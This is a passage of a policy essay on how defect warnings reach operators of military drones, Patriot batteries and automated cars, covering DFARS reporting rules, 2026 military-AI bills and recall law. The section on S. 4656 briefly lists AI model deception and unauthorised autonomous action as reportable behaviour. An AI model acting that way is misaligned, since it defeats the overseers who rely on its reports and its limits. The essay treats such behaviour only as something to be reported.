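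The Patriot Project Office could have worked out the twenty-hour limit from the Israeli data it received on 11 February. Officials assumed the Israeli case was unusual, which they could have checked in an afternoon by calling the other batteries.

They put their effort into correcting the software instead. But the new version needed wartime air and ground transport, which took ten days to get it to Dhahran, and a battery had to shut down for at least one to two hours to install any such change. A restart needed no delivery. With only what the office knew on 21 February, the day it sent its vague message, it could have written:

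> This warning applies to every Patriot battery that is defending against Scuds and has not installed the software released on 16 February. Your system loses accuracy the longer it runs. After about 20 hours without a restart, it cannot track a Scud. Restart it at least every 8 hours. This takes 60 to 90 seconds. Agree the times with neighbouring batteries so that you are not all off at once, and vary them from day to day. If you have already been running for more than 8 hours, restart as soon as another battery can cover you. The radar may detect a Scud and then fail to track it. Do not wait for this to happen before restarting. The new software corrects the fault and is on its way to you. Keep to this schedule until you have installed it. We will send an expected delivery date by 23 February.

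Restarting every eight hours would have left each battery without cover for at most four and a half minutes a day. Eight hours is a compromise, because the search window has already shifted by 20% by then and GAO suggests restarting "every few hours". Restarting every four hours would halve the shift but double the time without cover. With either interval, the crew at Dhahran would have had a reason to restart several times before the Scud arrived.

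### Whether people act on notices

The best evidence on this comes from website security, where researchers can send thousands of notices and check from outside who has acted. In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021) ran a randomised trial with 1,359 operators of German websites that were accidentally exposing files or server information. Within a month, 48.9% of the operators they notified had fixed everything, compared with 4.3% of a control group that got no notice. About half of those notified had still not fixed everything, even though the warning was free and accurate and the problem was easy to fix.

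Letters led 59.0% of recipients to fix the problem, compared with 40.0% for emails. Some emails probably went to spam folders, but letters also did slightly better among the 305 people who had definitely seen the message. Around nine in ten of this group fixed the problem. They were probably more diligent than average, so getting everyone to read a notice would not produce a 90% response, but many notices seem to fail because nobody reads them. Although it gave no phone number, nine recipients phoned the university, often saying they wanted to check that the notice was genuine.

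The researchers were strangers sending unsolicited messages, and a vendor writing to its own customers starts with more trust. Posting 500 letters cost the researchers about €400, but a letter is too slow for a fault that might cause a crash tonight. It helps to use a second channel besides email and to include a phone number that the recipient can check independently.

The evidence on whether longer explanations help is mixed. Half the notices in the trial described how an attacker could exploit the fault, which the researchers expected to motivate people. The fix rate was 45.3% with the description and 52.0% without it. Almost all of the difference came from the letters, and the researchers could not explain it. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) cites several earlier studies in which fuller messages raised the fix rate, and another in which they raised trust in the message.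 A vendor should probably test the wording on a few operators before sending the notice to all of them.

Too many warnings may also teach people to ignore them. Researchers have studied this alert fatigue mostly in medicine, where computers interrupt doctors with reminders and drug warnings. Studies there have found that clinicians override 49–96% of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York. They received more than 1.2 million reminders, and the typical clinician accepted about a fifth. With each additional reminder per patient visit, the likelihood of accepting any given one fell by 30%. If that effect compounds, three extra reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its former level (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).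 Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

However, clinicians did not tire of a reminder simply because it had been around for a while. Their acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no steady decline. Seeing more patients did not make them less responsive either. The study compared clinicians without experimentally varying the reminders they saw, so it can't prove that the extra reminders caused the drop. But its results suggest that volume and repetition are the problem, and a vendor can control both by sending a notice only to owners of the affected version and by no longer reminding those who have installed the fix.

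The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4. In some hospitals, staff deliberately disabled the alarms. Timing also affects whether people heed a warning. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's record "with a very specific goal" and dismissing a prompt about something else. The harbour officer is more likely to heed a warning about water if the controller displays it when she plans a route across a basin than if it appears every time she logs in.

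All of this concerns on-screen prompts that arrive many times a day, whereas a drone operator may get a few safety notices a year. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) is a closer match for the decision to warn early. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and a computer's advice, then decided whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that false alarms made them less willing to take precautions, but the effect was moderate.

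That is a reason to avoid careless warnings, but a weak reason to withhold a well-founded one. The headline finding also suggests stating the odds as a remedy. If the vendor writes "we think calm water is the cause, with about 70% confidence" and turns out to be wrong, the officer has less reason to feel misled. The vendor should still give her a plain instruction alongside the percentage, since she has to decide whether to fly.

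### What to leave out

Armed forces and their suppliers have a serious objection to detailed notices, which is that an enemy could exploit them. If an enemy learns that a drone can't tell where it is over calm water without satellite signals, it knows where to put a jammer. If Iraq had known in 1991 that a Patriot battery could not track a Scud after running for twenty hours, it could have aimed at places where the batteries had been running for days.

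The vendor can often tell operators a system's operating limit without explaining the mechanism behind it. The instruction "Restart every 8 hours" would have protected a Patriot crew that knew nothing about 24-bit arithmetic, and would also have concealed the real threshold of twenty hours. The website trial gives this approach some support, because owners who got no description of a possible attack were at least as likely to fix the fault as owners who got one. Both groups learned exactly what was exposed, so the result supports leaving out how to exploit a weakness, but not being vague about where it is.

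A warning that states only a limit, without the reason for it, still reveals something useful to an enemy. An enemy who reads "no flights over water without satellite positioning" can guess the weakness behind the rule, and one who learns that every battery restarts at midnight can fire just after that. Leaving out the reason also makes it harder for operators to recognize similar dangers that the rule doesn't name. An officer told only to "avoid open water" may not realize that a flooded quay could confuse the camera in the same way.

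For each detail, the vendor should ask whether knowing it would change how an operator flies. Operators usually need to know the trigger and the symptoms, while the faulty line of code and the jamming power used in the tests can usually go in a separate annex for engineers. If a detail would help both the operator and the enemy, a military vendor can send it through a protected channel, provided operators have access to it. Secrecy is also less useful when the enemy is causing the failures, since the side doing the jamming can often watch the drones come down.

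Company lawyers worry that a notice describing a fault may become evidence for the next person who sues. The vendor can limit this risk by saying only what it knows. The FDA states that its early notices do not mean it has definitively concluded that the device caused the harm. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also prevents plaintiffs from using a precaution that a company took after an injury to prove that its product was defective or needed a warning. But the rule does not apply to injuries that happen after the notice, and courts often allow plaintiffs to use the internal investigation that led to the notice.

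For the same reason, staying silent is a poor defence. If a plaintiff obtains the investigation, its dates will show when the engineers first suspected the cause. In the 120-drone fleet, after a month's delay the maker would probably have three or four later crashes to explain.

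## Military contracts: how a defect report travels to the unit

A vendor that sells to the US military may have to report a defect in less than thirty days. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts gives the company 72 hours to report certain dangerous defects, and that period can begin well before its engineers have proved the cause. The report goes to the officials who manage the contract. Passing it on to a soldier who operates a drone depends on a procedure that has no deadlines and on each service's own safety messages.

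### What the contractor has to report

The clause comes from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds the Pentagon's own rules to those for all federal purchasing. Its number is 252.246-7003. The current version, DFARS's *Notification of Potential Safety Issues* (2023), depends on the idea of a "safety impact", which means any of the following:

- death, permanent disability (total or partial), or an injury or work-related illness that puts someone in hospital;
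- the loss of a weapon system;
- property damage above $1,000,000.

Contractors must report every nonconformance or deficiency in a system or its integral components that may result in a safety impact, even if nobody has been harmed yet. If the harbour drone belonged to the Army, the vendor would have to report a defect that made it stray seventy metres without touching anything, as long as the next drift could put someone in hospital.

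The rule is stricter for parts that the government has identified as critical safety items. Contractors must report every nonconformance in these parts, even if it looks harmless. The Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Notification Requirements for Critical Safety Items* (2007), which adopted the clause, explains that this is because small businesses supply many of these parts and may not know what machine a part will go into. Such a firm can tell that a bolt is the wrong size, but not whether the error could make an aircraft crash.

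The 72 hours begin when the contractor discovers or acquires "credible information", meaning information that "supports a reasonable belief that an event has occurred or will occur". This is a much lower standard than proof. The flight log from the harbour shows the drone leaving its route while the officer's screen showed it on course, which probably supports a reasonable belief that other drones will drift too, even if nobody yet knows why. A cautious vendor would count the 72 hours from the day its engineers read the log, not from the day they finish the test flights.

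Within that time, the contractor must tell two officials: the procuring contracting officer, who awarded the contract, and the administrative contracting officer, who oversees the work under it. A written report is due within five working days. It must contain:

- a summary of the defect or nonconformance;
- a chronology of events;
- the items that may be affected, as far as the contractor knows;
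- a contact person for analysing and resolving the problem;
- any other relevant information.

The list doesn't expressly include an instruction for the user, so a vendor could arguably comply without describing what the pilot will see on the screen or what she should do immediately. A buyer can fix this by adding a draft notice to operators as a sixth item in the contract.

Several companies objected to the 72-hour deadline. One warned that contractors would report too much because they would have no time to investigate first, and others proposed periods ranging from three business days to thirty working days. The Pentagon kept the deadline, explaining that the first message only has to alert the customer to the problem, give a basic understanding of it and provide a contact. But it extended the deadline for the written report to five working days. It also raised the threshold for property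 damage from the proposed $200,000 to $1,000,000, to match a military safety standard.

Contractors must pass the same duty down to subcontractors that supply critical safety items, systems and their components, or repair and support services. A subcontractor reports to the company above it and, if it knows who the government's contracting officers are, also to them. One commenter in the Federal Register complained that this would let subcontractors bypass the main contractor before it could check the information. For autonomous systems, this direct route is an advantage because one company often writes the software and another builds the vehicle, as with the Navy's drone boats. The software supplier may find a fault first, and the main contractor may have reasons to keep it quiet. But the supplier can use the route only if it knows whom to contact, so the buyer should require every relevant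 subcontract to include the two officers' addresses.

Notifying the government is neither an admission of responsibility nor a release from liability. A commenter argued that this wouldn't protect companies from third-party lawsuits and wanted the government to cover the cost. The Pentagon replied that it could not promise to pay potentially unlimited sums without express authority from Congress. An injured bystander can therefore still sue a vendor that reports a defect.

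### From the contracting officer to the program office

Procedures, Guidance, and Information (PGI), a companion to DFARS, sets out what officials must do when a report arrives. Its *Notification of potential safety issues* requires the procuring contracting officer to advise the affected program office, or the manager responsible for stocks of the item, and ask for someone to assess the impact and recommend a response. The administrative contracting officer must confirm that every program office, stock manager and contract office that might have the defective items knows about the problem. This check is useful because the same part may be in several systems that different offices manage.

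The procedure sets no deadline for any of these steps and names no operating unit as a recipient. It is meant to identify the affected equipment and make sure that engineers investigate and reduce the risk. Warning the crews would be one way to reduce it, but the procedure doesn't make anyone responsible for warning them.

The Pentagon deliberately set no deadline for the government to act on a report. When a commenter asked for one, the Pentagon answered that the time it needed to respond and investigate would depend on the circumstances. That is a good reason not to put a deadline on the investigation, which may take months. But forwarding the report could still have a deadline, since an official can forward a three-line email within an hour in almost any circumstances. A buyer setting up a similar process could give officials 24 hours to pass on the contractor's first message and leave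 the investigation open-ended.

### From the program office to the flight line

Each service has its own way of sending defect reports to its units. The Army's aviation command sends safety-of-flight messages, which can ground an aircraft or restrict how crews fly it, and aviation safety action messages for less urgent problems. The Air Force uses time-compliance technical orders, which instruct units to inspect or modify equipment by a set time, and safety supplements, which change the manuals. The Navy and Marine Corps use technical directives for the equipment and interim changes for the flight manuals.

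For crewed aircraft, these messages have an advantage over ordinary email because maintenance crews keep records for each aircraft by serial number. When an urgent order arrives, they enter it in the records of every affected aircraft, and nobody should fly one until someone has signed for the work. The pilot checks those records before take-off, so she can learn of the problem even if she never sees the message. The notice about the harbour drone went to an address in the purchasing department, where no such check would reveal it.

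This system is less suited to warnings about autonomous behaviour. A mechanic can replace a cracked bracket and sign for it, but an instruction not to fly over calm water has to go into the operator's manual, training and, ideally, the route-planning software. Small commercial drones may also arrive with only the vendor's manual, outside the system of technical orders. Units that depend on informal contacts with vendors, as the 173rd Airborne Brigade did, could easily miss a formal notice. Even with a major aircraft, information about a known hazard can get stuck inside the service, as happened with the V-22 tiltrotor.

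Britain puts more responsibility on the operating side. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. After an independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave, the defence ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority and a system of "duty holders", named officers who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. A duty holder has a strong reason to ask the program office what the vendor has found, but may still not receive the information.

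### Three weeks in October

A hypothetical timeline shows where delays can occur. Suppose the Army owns all 120 harbour drones, the fault still appears once in 2,000 sorties, and everyone meets every deadline in the clause.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Deadline in the clause or PGI |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 1 October, 10:00 | The vendor's engineers read the crash log and realise that other drones may drift | The clock starts |
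| Sunday 4 October, 09:00 | The vendor emails both contracting officers | 72 hours |
| Monday 5 October | The officers read the email | None |
| Wednesday 7 October | The procuring officer advises the program office | None |
| Thursday 8 October | The vendor sends its written report | 5 working days |
| Thursday 15 October | The program office's engineers agree on an interim limit | None |
| Tuesday 20 October | The Army sends a safety message | None |
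| Friday 23 October | Pilots hear about the limit before their first flight of the day | None |

The fleet flies 240 sorties a day, so at one failure per 2,000 sorties, about 0.12 failures are expected each day, or 2.6 over the 22 days from discovery to briefing. About 0.4 of these would occur during the contractor's three days and about 2.3 during the government's nineteen. Cutting the contractor's deadline in half would prevent at most 0.2 failures. If the officers sent the units a provisional warning on the Monday they read the email, they could prevent up to 2.2.

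The government's dates in the timeline are invented but plausible. In 1991, the Patriot Project Office took ten days to turn the Israeli data into a warning. In the timeline, the Army sends a message thirteen days after advising the program office, which is only slightly longer.

The contract could shorten the wait by requiring the vendor to copy its first message to a safety officer in each unit. Program offices may object that units would ground useful equipment because of an unchecked report. The vendor could mark the message as provisional and explain that orders will come only through the chain of command. The unit's commander could then decide whether to avoid the harbour for a few nights.

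### Failures the clause may miss

If the harbour drone meets its specification, the vendor could argue that there is no nonconformance to report. But contractors must also report a "deficiency", which the clause doesn't define and which could reasonably include a dangerous design. When a commenter asked whether software bugs with no effect on safety counted, the Pentagon referred to the test of whether a problem may result in a safety impact, which suggests that a dangerous bug does count. A buyer can avoid the argument by defining a reportable deficiency as any behaviour that could have a safety impact under foreseeable conditions, whether or not it meets the specification.

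The duty covers items that the government has acquired, or that the contractor has serviced for it, under the contract. Drones in the vendor's own test fleet are not among these items. But if a test drone crashes while running the same software as the Army's drones, the crash may well be credible information about a defect in the Army's fleet. The vendor then has to decide how similar the two versions are, which outsiders cannot easily check. Disputes about what a company should have disclosed, such as the one over the V-BAT drone, could depend on this kind of judgement. The simplest remedy is a contract term that requires the vendor to report every crash of the same model, with the software version, and leaves the comparison to the buyer.

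Faults in cheap drones can fall below the reporting thresholds. Losing a $50,000 reconnaissance drone in a dock causes far less than $1,000,000 in damage, and it is unclear whether the drone counts as a "weapon system". An attack drone is supposed to destroy itself, so the loss of one can hardly be what triggers a report. For these systems, the vendor's duty to report will usually depend on whether the fault could kill or hospitalise someone. The vendor may not have to report a fault that makes reconnaissance drones lose their way and land behind enemy lines, although the unit would want to know.

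Whether a defect report reaches the unit can also depend on how the military buys the drone. DFARS's *Notification of potential safety issues* requires contracting officers to include the clause even when they buy commercial products, but purchases small enough for a government charge card generally don't carry such clauses. In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to treat small drones as consumables rather than durable property. That makes them easier to buy and replace, but it may leave the Army without a record of which unit has which drone, so a program office with a warning might not know where to send it.

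Many new systems begin under "other transaction" agreements, which let the Pentagon buy prototypes without most of its ordinary procurement rules. The Defense Innovation Unit relies heavily on these agreements. The DFARS clause doesn't apply to them unless the parties include it, so military units may receive the least tested equipment under contracts with no standard duty to report its defects. Adding the clause takes a page of text, and the parties can lower the damage threshold at the same time.

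A foreign government can buy American weapons through the Pentagon or directly from the company. In a Pentagon sale, the US government signs the contract with the vendor, so the clause can apply, but the warning has to go through the American program office to reach the foreign customer. In a direct sale, the customer has only the rights it negotiated, and US export controls may also restrict how much technical detail the vendor can share about the fault. The customer should settle this before delivery, since applying for a new export licence after a crash would take far longer than 72 hours.

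The clause itself could also change. In April 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the federal purchasing rules that would remove most provisions not required by statute. The 2003 law behind this clause required the Pentagon to examine standards and procedures for timely notification, but it didn't prescribe the 72 hours or the five contents. The January 2023 version is still the published text, but agencies have put much of the rewrite into effect through "deviations", which override the published rules before a formal amendment. Anyone relying on the clause therefore needs the version in the signed contract, which may differ from the published one.

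### The shared defect database

The same faulty component may be in equipment from a dozen companies. US and Canadian agencies and contractors warn one another about such parts through a database called the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP). Five commenters wanted the Pentagon to make GIDEP the channel for safety notifications. The Pentagon declined, replying in the Federal Register that contractors should use the fastest method, which often might not be GIDEP.

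Since 2019, a separate federal clause has required many contractors to report to GIDEP within 60 days when they find counterfeit parts, or serious nonconformances in common parts, among items bought for a government contract. The safety clause allows 72 hours. The people who search GIDEP are mostly quality and parts specialists rather than pilots.

GIDEP is still valuable when several drone makers buy a defective inertial sensor from the same supplier, because one maker's report could lead the others to check their stock before their drones crash. GIDEP is much less likely to help with the harbour fault, which comes from software the vendor wrote for its own product. A competitor's drone might have the same weakness over calm water, but the clause gives the vendor no reason to tell its rivals about a flaw in its own design.

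### What operators of autonomous weapons must know

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, comes closest to a rule about what operators must know. The 2023 version requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The services must also provide training and doctrine that help operators and commanders understand the system's abilities and limits in realistic conditions. After a change to the system, testers must check that its safety features still work.

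These duties could bring a finding to the operator. If a vendor discovers that a weapon misidentifies vehicles in snow, training that doesn't mention snow no longer gives operators an accurate picture of the weapon's limits. But the directive doesn't set a deadline for updating the training or require the vendor to send its findings to the trainers. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't cover a reconnaissance drone with the harbour fault.

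Officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the directive's requirements for an urgent military need (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Under a law for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and explain which system it covers, why it is necessary and how long it will last. The notice goes to congressional committees, but a crew about to use the weapon has at least as much need to know that the weapon skipped the usual review.

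### Two bills from 2026

Members of Congress proposed new reporting schemes for military AI in 2026. Section 1501 of the annual defence bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a central Pentagon program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The committee's cyber and technology subcommittee drafted the section. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would require reports from companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models.

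| | Existing DFARS clause | House section 1501 | Senate bill S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Contractors and subcontractors with the clause in their contracts | Not specified | Suppliers of "frontier" models that the Defense Secretary designates |
| What they report | Defects that may have a safety impact | AI incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities | Security breaches, vulnerabilities and newly found dangerous behaviour |
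| Deadline | 72 hours, then 5 working days for the written report | "Prompt" | 72 hours or 7 days |
| First recipient | Two contracting officers | An official whom the Defense Secretary chooses | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Duty to tell the units using the system | None | Alerts "as appropriate" | None stated |

Section 1501 would cover much more than the DFARS clause. An incident would include any event in which an AI system worked outside its approved limits, materially degraded a mission, or behaved in a way that could have caused significant harm under foreseeable circumstances. If the harbour drone strayed, it would qualify even if it returned undamaged and complied with its specification. The program would also need a way to get timely access to logs and model information, which would help when the vendor holds the only copy.

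The official in charge would sort each report by whether it needed a response across the whole department, within one program or locally. Only department-wide cases would require a written correction plan and a check that its measures were in place before anyone could continue using the system. The check would confirm that a fix was installed, but not necessarily that it worked. A navigation fault in one drone model would probably count as a program-level problem. The official would then coordinate whatever response seemed appropriate, and units could keep flying the drone in the meantime.

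Soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could all report problems through a protected channel. The law firm Wiley Rein warns in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that this may give contractors less protection than they hope. The draft promises only that they will not face adverse contract action on the basis of the report alone, so the Pentagon could still penalise a company for the defect that the report revealed. The draft is also unclear about how far it would protect an engineer from her own employer, although a separate federal law already protects contractors' staff who disclose certain dangers.

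S. 4656 is narrower and more precise. Contractors would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), foreign espionage, compromised supplies or tampering with data. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning" behaviour that they had not previously disclosed, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. Judging whether a strange output is serious can take longer than noticing a theft, which may justify the longer deadline. But someone relying on the model during an operation may need to know about dangerous behaviour sooner than about a theft.

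Under the bill, the Defense Secretary would pass each report to the contracting officer, several technology and purchasing offices, the National Security Agency's AI security centre and Cyber Command. The Secretary could add other parts of the department, including units in the field, but the bill doesn't expressly list those units. It also sets no deadline for passing reports on within the Pentagon, while Congress would have to be told within seven days, so the armed services committees could learn about a fault before the soldiers using the model.

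Another part of the bill would require training for the person accountable for decisions in any use of AI that the Pentagon classes as high-consequence. The training would have to cover the system's limits and failure modes well enough for that role. If the bill also required officials to update this training after each relevant report, the vendor's findings would reach the people who need them.

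Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The House passed its annual defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The Senate's version stalled that month when a vote to move it forward went 50 to 46, short of the sixty needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition to the Trump administration's handling of the Iran war.

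Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, report that Senate majority leader John Thune said on 3 December that the defence bill had "come together" and could pass if it joined a larger package. Four days later, Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators had ended the weekend without a deal and that the text was likely to come out that day. Section 1501 could change or disappear in the final version. The draft would place it in Title 10 of the US Code as section 2224b, a useful number to search for.

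The Senate referred S. 4656 to its Armed Services Committee on 2 June. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it or add its contents to another bill. Another House proposal, the *Defense AI Reliability and Reporting Act* (FastDemocracy, 2026), went to committee on 31 August and faces the same deadline.

### The case for lighter rules

The Pentagon's leaders have argued that delay is the greater danger. In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Section 1512 of the House subcommittee's draft sets a similar goal of putting new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. A unit that waits two years for a thoroughly tested drone may lose soldiers in that time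 whom even a flawed drone could have saved.

Reporting requirements might add to the delay. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* suggests that companies may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if they have to report a wide range of weaknesses. Section 1501's definitions are broad, and if units report every dropped video link as a degraded mission, the official in charge could receive thousands of reports and miss the one about a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle.

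But much of the argument for speed concerns steps taken before a system enters service, and defect reports usually come afterwards. By then the vendor has already found the fault, and sending the first message takes little time. Fast fielding also makes these reports more valuable. If a fault appears once in 2,000 flights, a test programme of 3,000 flights has about a 78% chance of encountering it, compared with 14% for a programme of 300. When the military cuts testing that far, frontline units will probably be the first to encounter the fault, and they need to hear quickly what other units have found.

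Formal assessments won't fill that gap soon. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing its AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major ones. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so a model that a small targeting team uses might not qualify.

Advocates of speed have a stronger case when a rule would stop a unit from using a system. Commanders should be able to accept the risk of a flawed drone, but they can do so sensibly only if they know about the flaw. Congress could therefore set a short deadline for telling units about a fault and give commanders more freedom to decide whether to keep flying.

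The 30-day plan for new models calls for a registry of the version history, performance and security status of each AI system on the Pentagon's shared platforms. If the registry also listed the units using each version, an official with an urgent warning would know where to send it.

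## Vehicles: recalls, software fixes and crash reports

American carmakers know where to send an urgent warning because every state registers vehicles and records who owns them. Recall law uses those records and, unlike the Pentagon's clause, specifies what the letter to owners must say. But Congress passed the original law in 1966, for owners who drove their own cars and took them to a garage for repairs. Software updates have made many of those garage visits unnecessary, and a robotaxi has no driver to write to.

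### From a defect to a letter

Under US law, a safety defect can be anything in a vehicle's design, construction or performance that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, even if the vehicle meets every federal standard and works exactly as its engineers intended. A federal appeals court held in 1975 that a significant number of failures in normal use is enough to establish a defect, and that what counts as significant depends partly on how important the part is to safe driving. The law also covers software. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) classes both automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems as "motor vehicle equipment" under it.

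The maker normally decides whether a defect exists. NHTSA can investigate and eventually order a recall, but the maker can fight the order in court, so most disputes end in a negotiated recall. Companies often call their recalls voluntary, which means only that the agency didn't have to order them. Once a maker decides that it has a safety defect, it must carry out the remaining steps.

| Step | What the maker must do | Time limit | Law |
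|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Judge in good faith whether a defect affects safety | None fixed | 49 U.S.C. 30102 and 30118 |
| Report to NHTSA | Identify the vehicles and describe the defect, then add the chronology and remedy | 5 working days after the decision | 49 CFR 573.6 |
| Letter to owners | Write to the registered owners, after sending NHTSA a draft | 60 days after the report | 49 U.S.C. 30119; 49 CFR 577.5 and 577.7 |
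| Remedy | Repair or replace the vehicle, or refund its price less depreciation, at no charge | A reasonable time | 49 U.S.C. 30120 |

International Harvester, a truck maker, asked for fifteen days to report defects, according to Carter (1971), *FMVSR Interpretation*, but the limit is still five. Under *49 C.F.R. Part 573*, the five days begin when someone determines that the defect is related to safety, so a carmaker can put off the deadline by continuing to study the problem. The Pentagon's 72 hours begin with credible information, which usually comes much earlier. A federal court narrowed the carmakers' loophole in 1983, ruling that the duty to report also arises when a maker should have recognised the defect, but outsiders can seldom prove that the maker should have done so without the company's internal records.

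The letter comes close to the usable notice that the harbour officer needed. The statute, as OpenJurist reproduces it, requires the maker to describe the defect clearly and evaluate the risk. The regulation adds the conditions that may trigger the malfunction, any warning signs, and precautions the owner can take before the repair. The Code of Federal Regulations also sets the form and order of the opening statements, which tell the owner that this is a legal notice about a safety defect. The maker may not imply that the owner's own car is fine. If the repair isn't ready, the maker must send an interim letter within the 60 days and a second letter later.

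These rules partly account for owners whose vehicles are driven by other people. A leasing company must forward the letter to its customer within ten days if the lease lasts at least four months. A large rental company generally has one or two days to stop renting out a recalled car, and can't rent it out again until it is repaired. Neither rule covers an employer whose staff drive company vans. The employer gets the letter about a van, and the van's driver is in the same position as the harbour officer.

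### When the fix arrives before the letter

In September 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, Tesla sent its cars an update that helped Autopilot detect flashing lights in the dark, but it didn't file a recall. NHTSA wrote to ask why, and told the company that a maker who uses an update to reduce an unreasonable safety risk must file one. A maker that fixes a defect with an over-the-air update therefore still has to send the defect report to NHTSA and the letter to owners.

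A car can install new software overnight, though, while the recall letter may take two months. Until then, the driver has only the release notes on the car's screen, and the recall rules don't prescribe what those notes contain. She would learn almost nothing about what had been going wrong from a note such as "Improved safety alerts". By the time the letter arrives with its advice on precautions, the update has supposedly removed the fault, so she has little reason to read it.

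The best-known example is Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023, which covered nearly every Tesla on American roads. It concerned Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane while the driver watches the road. After more than two years of investigation, NHTSA had concluded that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall. It reported the defect on 12 December and began sending the software update at about the same time. The recall letters to owners weren't due until 10 February.

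The update made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on Autosteer away from highways, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly ignored warnings. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its first investigation, which had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part, and immediately opened another into whether the remedy worked. The agency cited crashes in cars that already had the update and its own preliminary tests. It also noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

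A few weeks later NHTSA reported 20 crashes after the update. With two million cars on the road, some crashes would happen even if the update had cut the risk sharply, and the count doesn't include the mileage needed to tell whether it did. The complaint about opting in is harder to answer. Drivers are unlikely to switch on a stricter setting, or leave it on, unless they understand that people like them stopped watching the road and crashed. For that part of the remedy to work, Tesla had to explain the problem as well as change the software.

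Updates can also cause defects. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses because a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking it, and move the car off while the red lights were still flashing. In the report, the recalled product's "production dates" run from one software release to the next. To tell whether a recall like this covers their car, owners who drive would need to know its software version as well as its model year.

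### What the crash reports reveal

A recall report comes only after someone has decided that something is wrong. To learn about crashes before then, NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The current version, in effect since 16 June 2025, applies to the makers and operators it names and covers crashes in which the automation was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. It includes both automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, and "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

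A company has five calendar days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, this deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of these systems by the 15th of the following month, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The five days begin when the company hears of the crash, even if it hears from a newspaper or lawsuit and hasn't checked the claim. Missing the deadline can cost up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

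Companies had one day to report the worst of these crashes until 2025, when the deadline became five days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* justifies the change by saying that companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, that the agency often took several days to follow up, and that most companies also contacted it directly about serious crashes. This is reasonable if the reports go only to a regulator. The four extra days would matter much more if the reports went to people who could act on them the same evening.

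NHTSA publishes the data monthly. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the files give the company, the model, the month, the road conditions and a description of the crash, but omit the day and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. Companies may also claim confidentiality for three items:

- the name of the automation version;
- whether the car was inside its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to handle;
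- the narrative of what happened.

Another operator would probably want the details that companies claim are confidential. Without them, a fleet manager can learn that a car hit a barrier on a wet road in March, but not which software it was running or why it didn't stop. The agency withholds these details while its chief counsel considers the claim, which it may then reject. Companies have secrets worth protecting, but the name of the software version hardly seems like one, since owners need it to tell whether a warning applies to their car.

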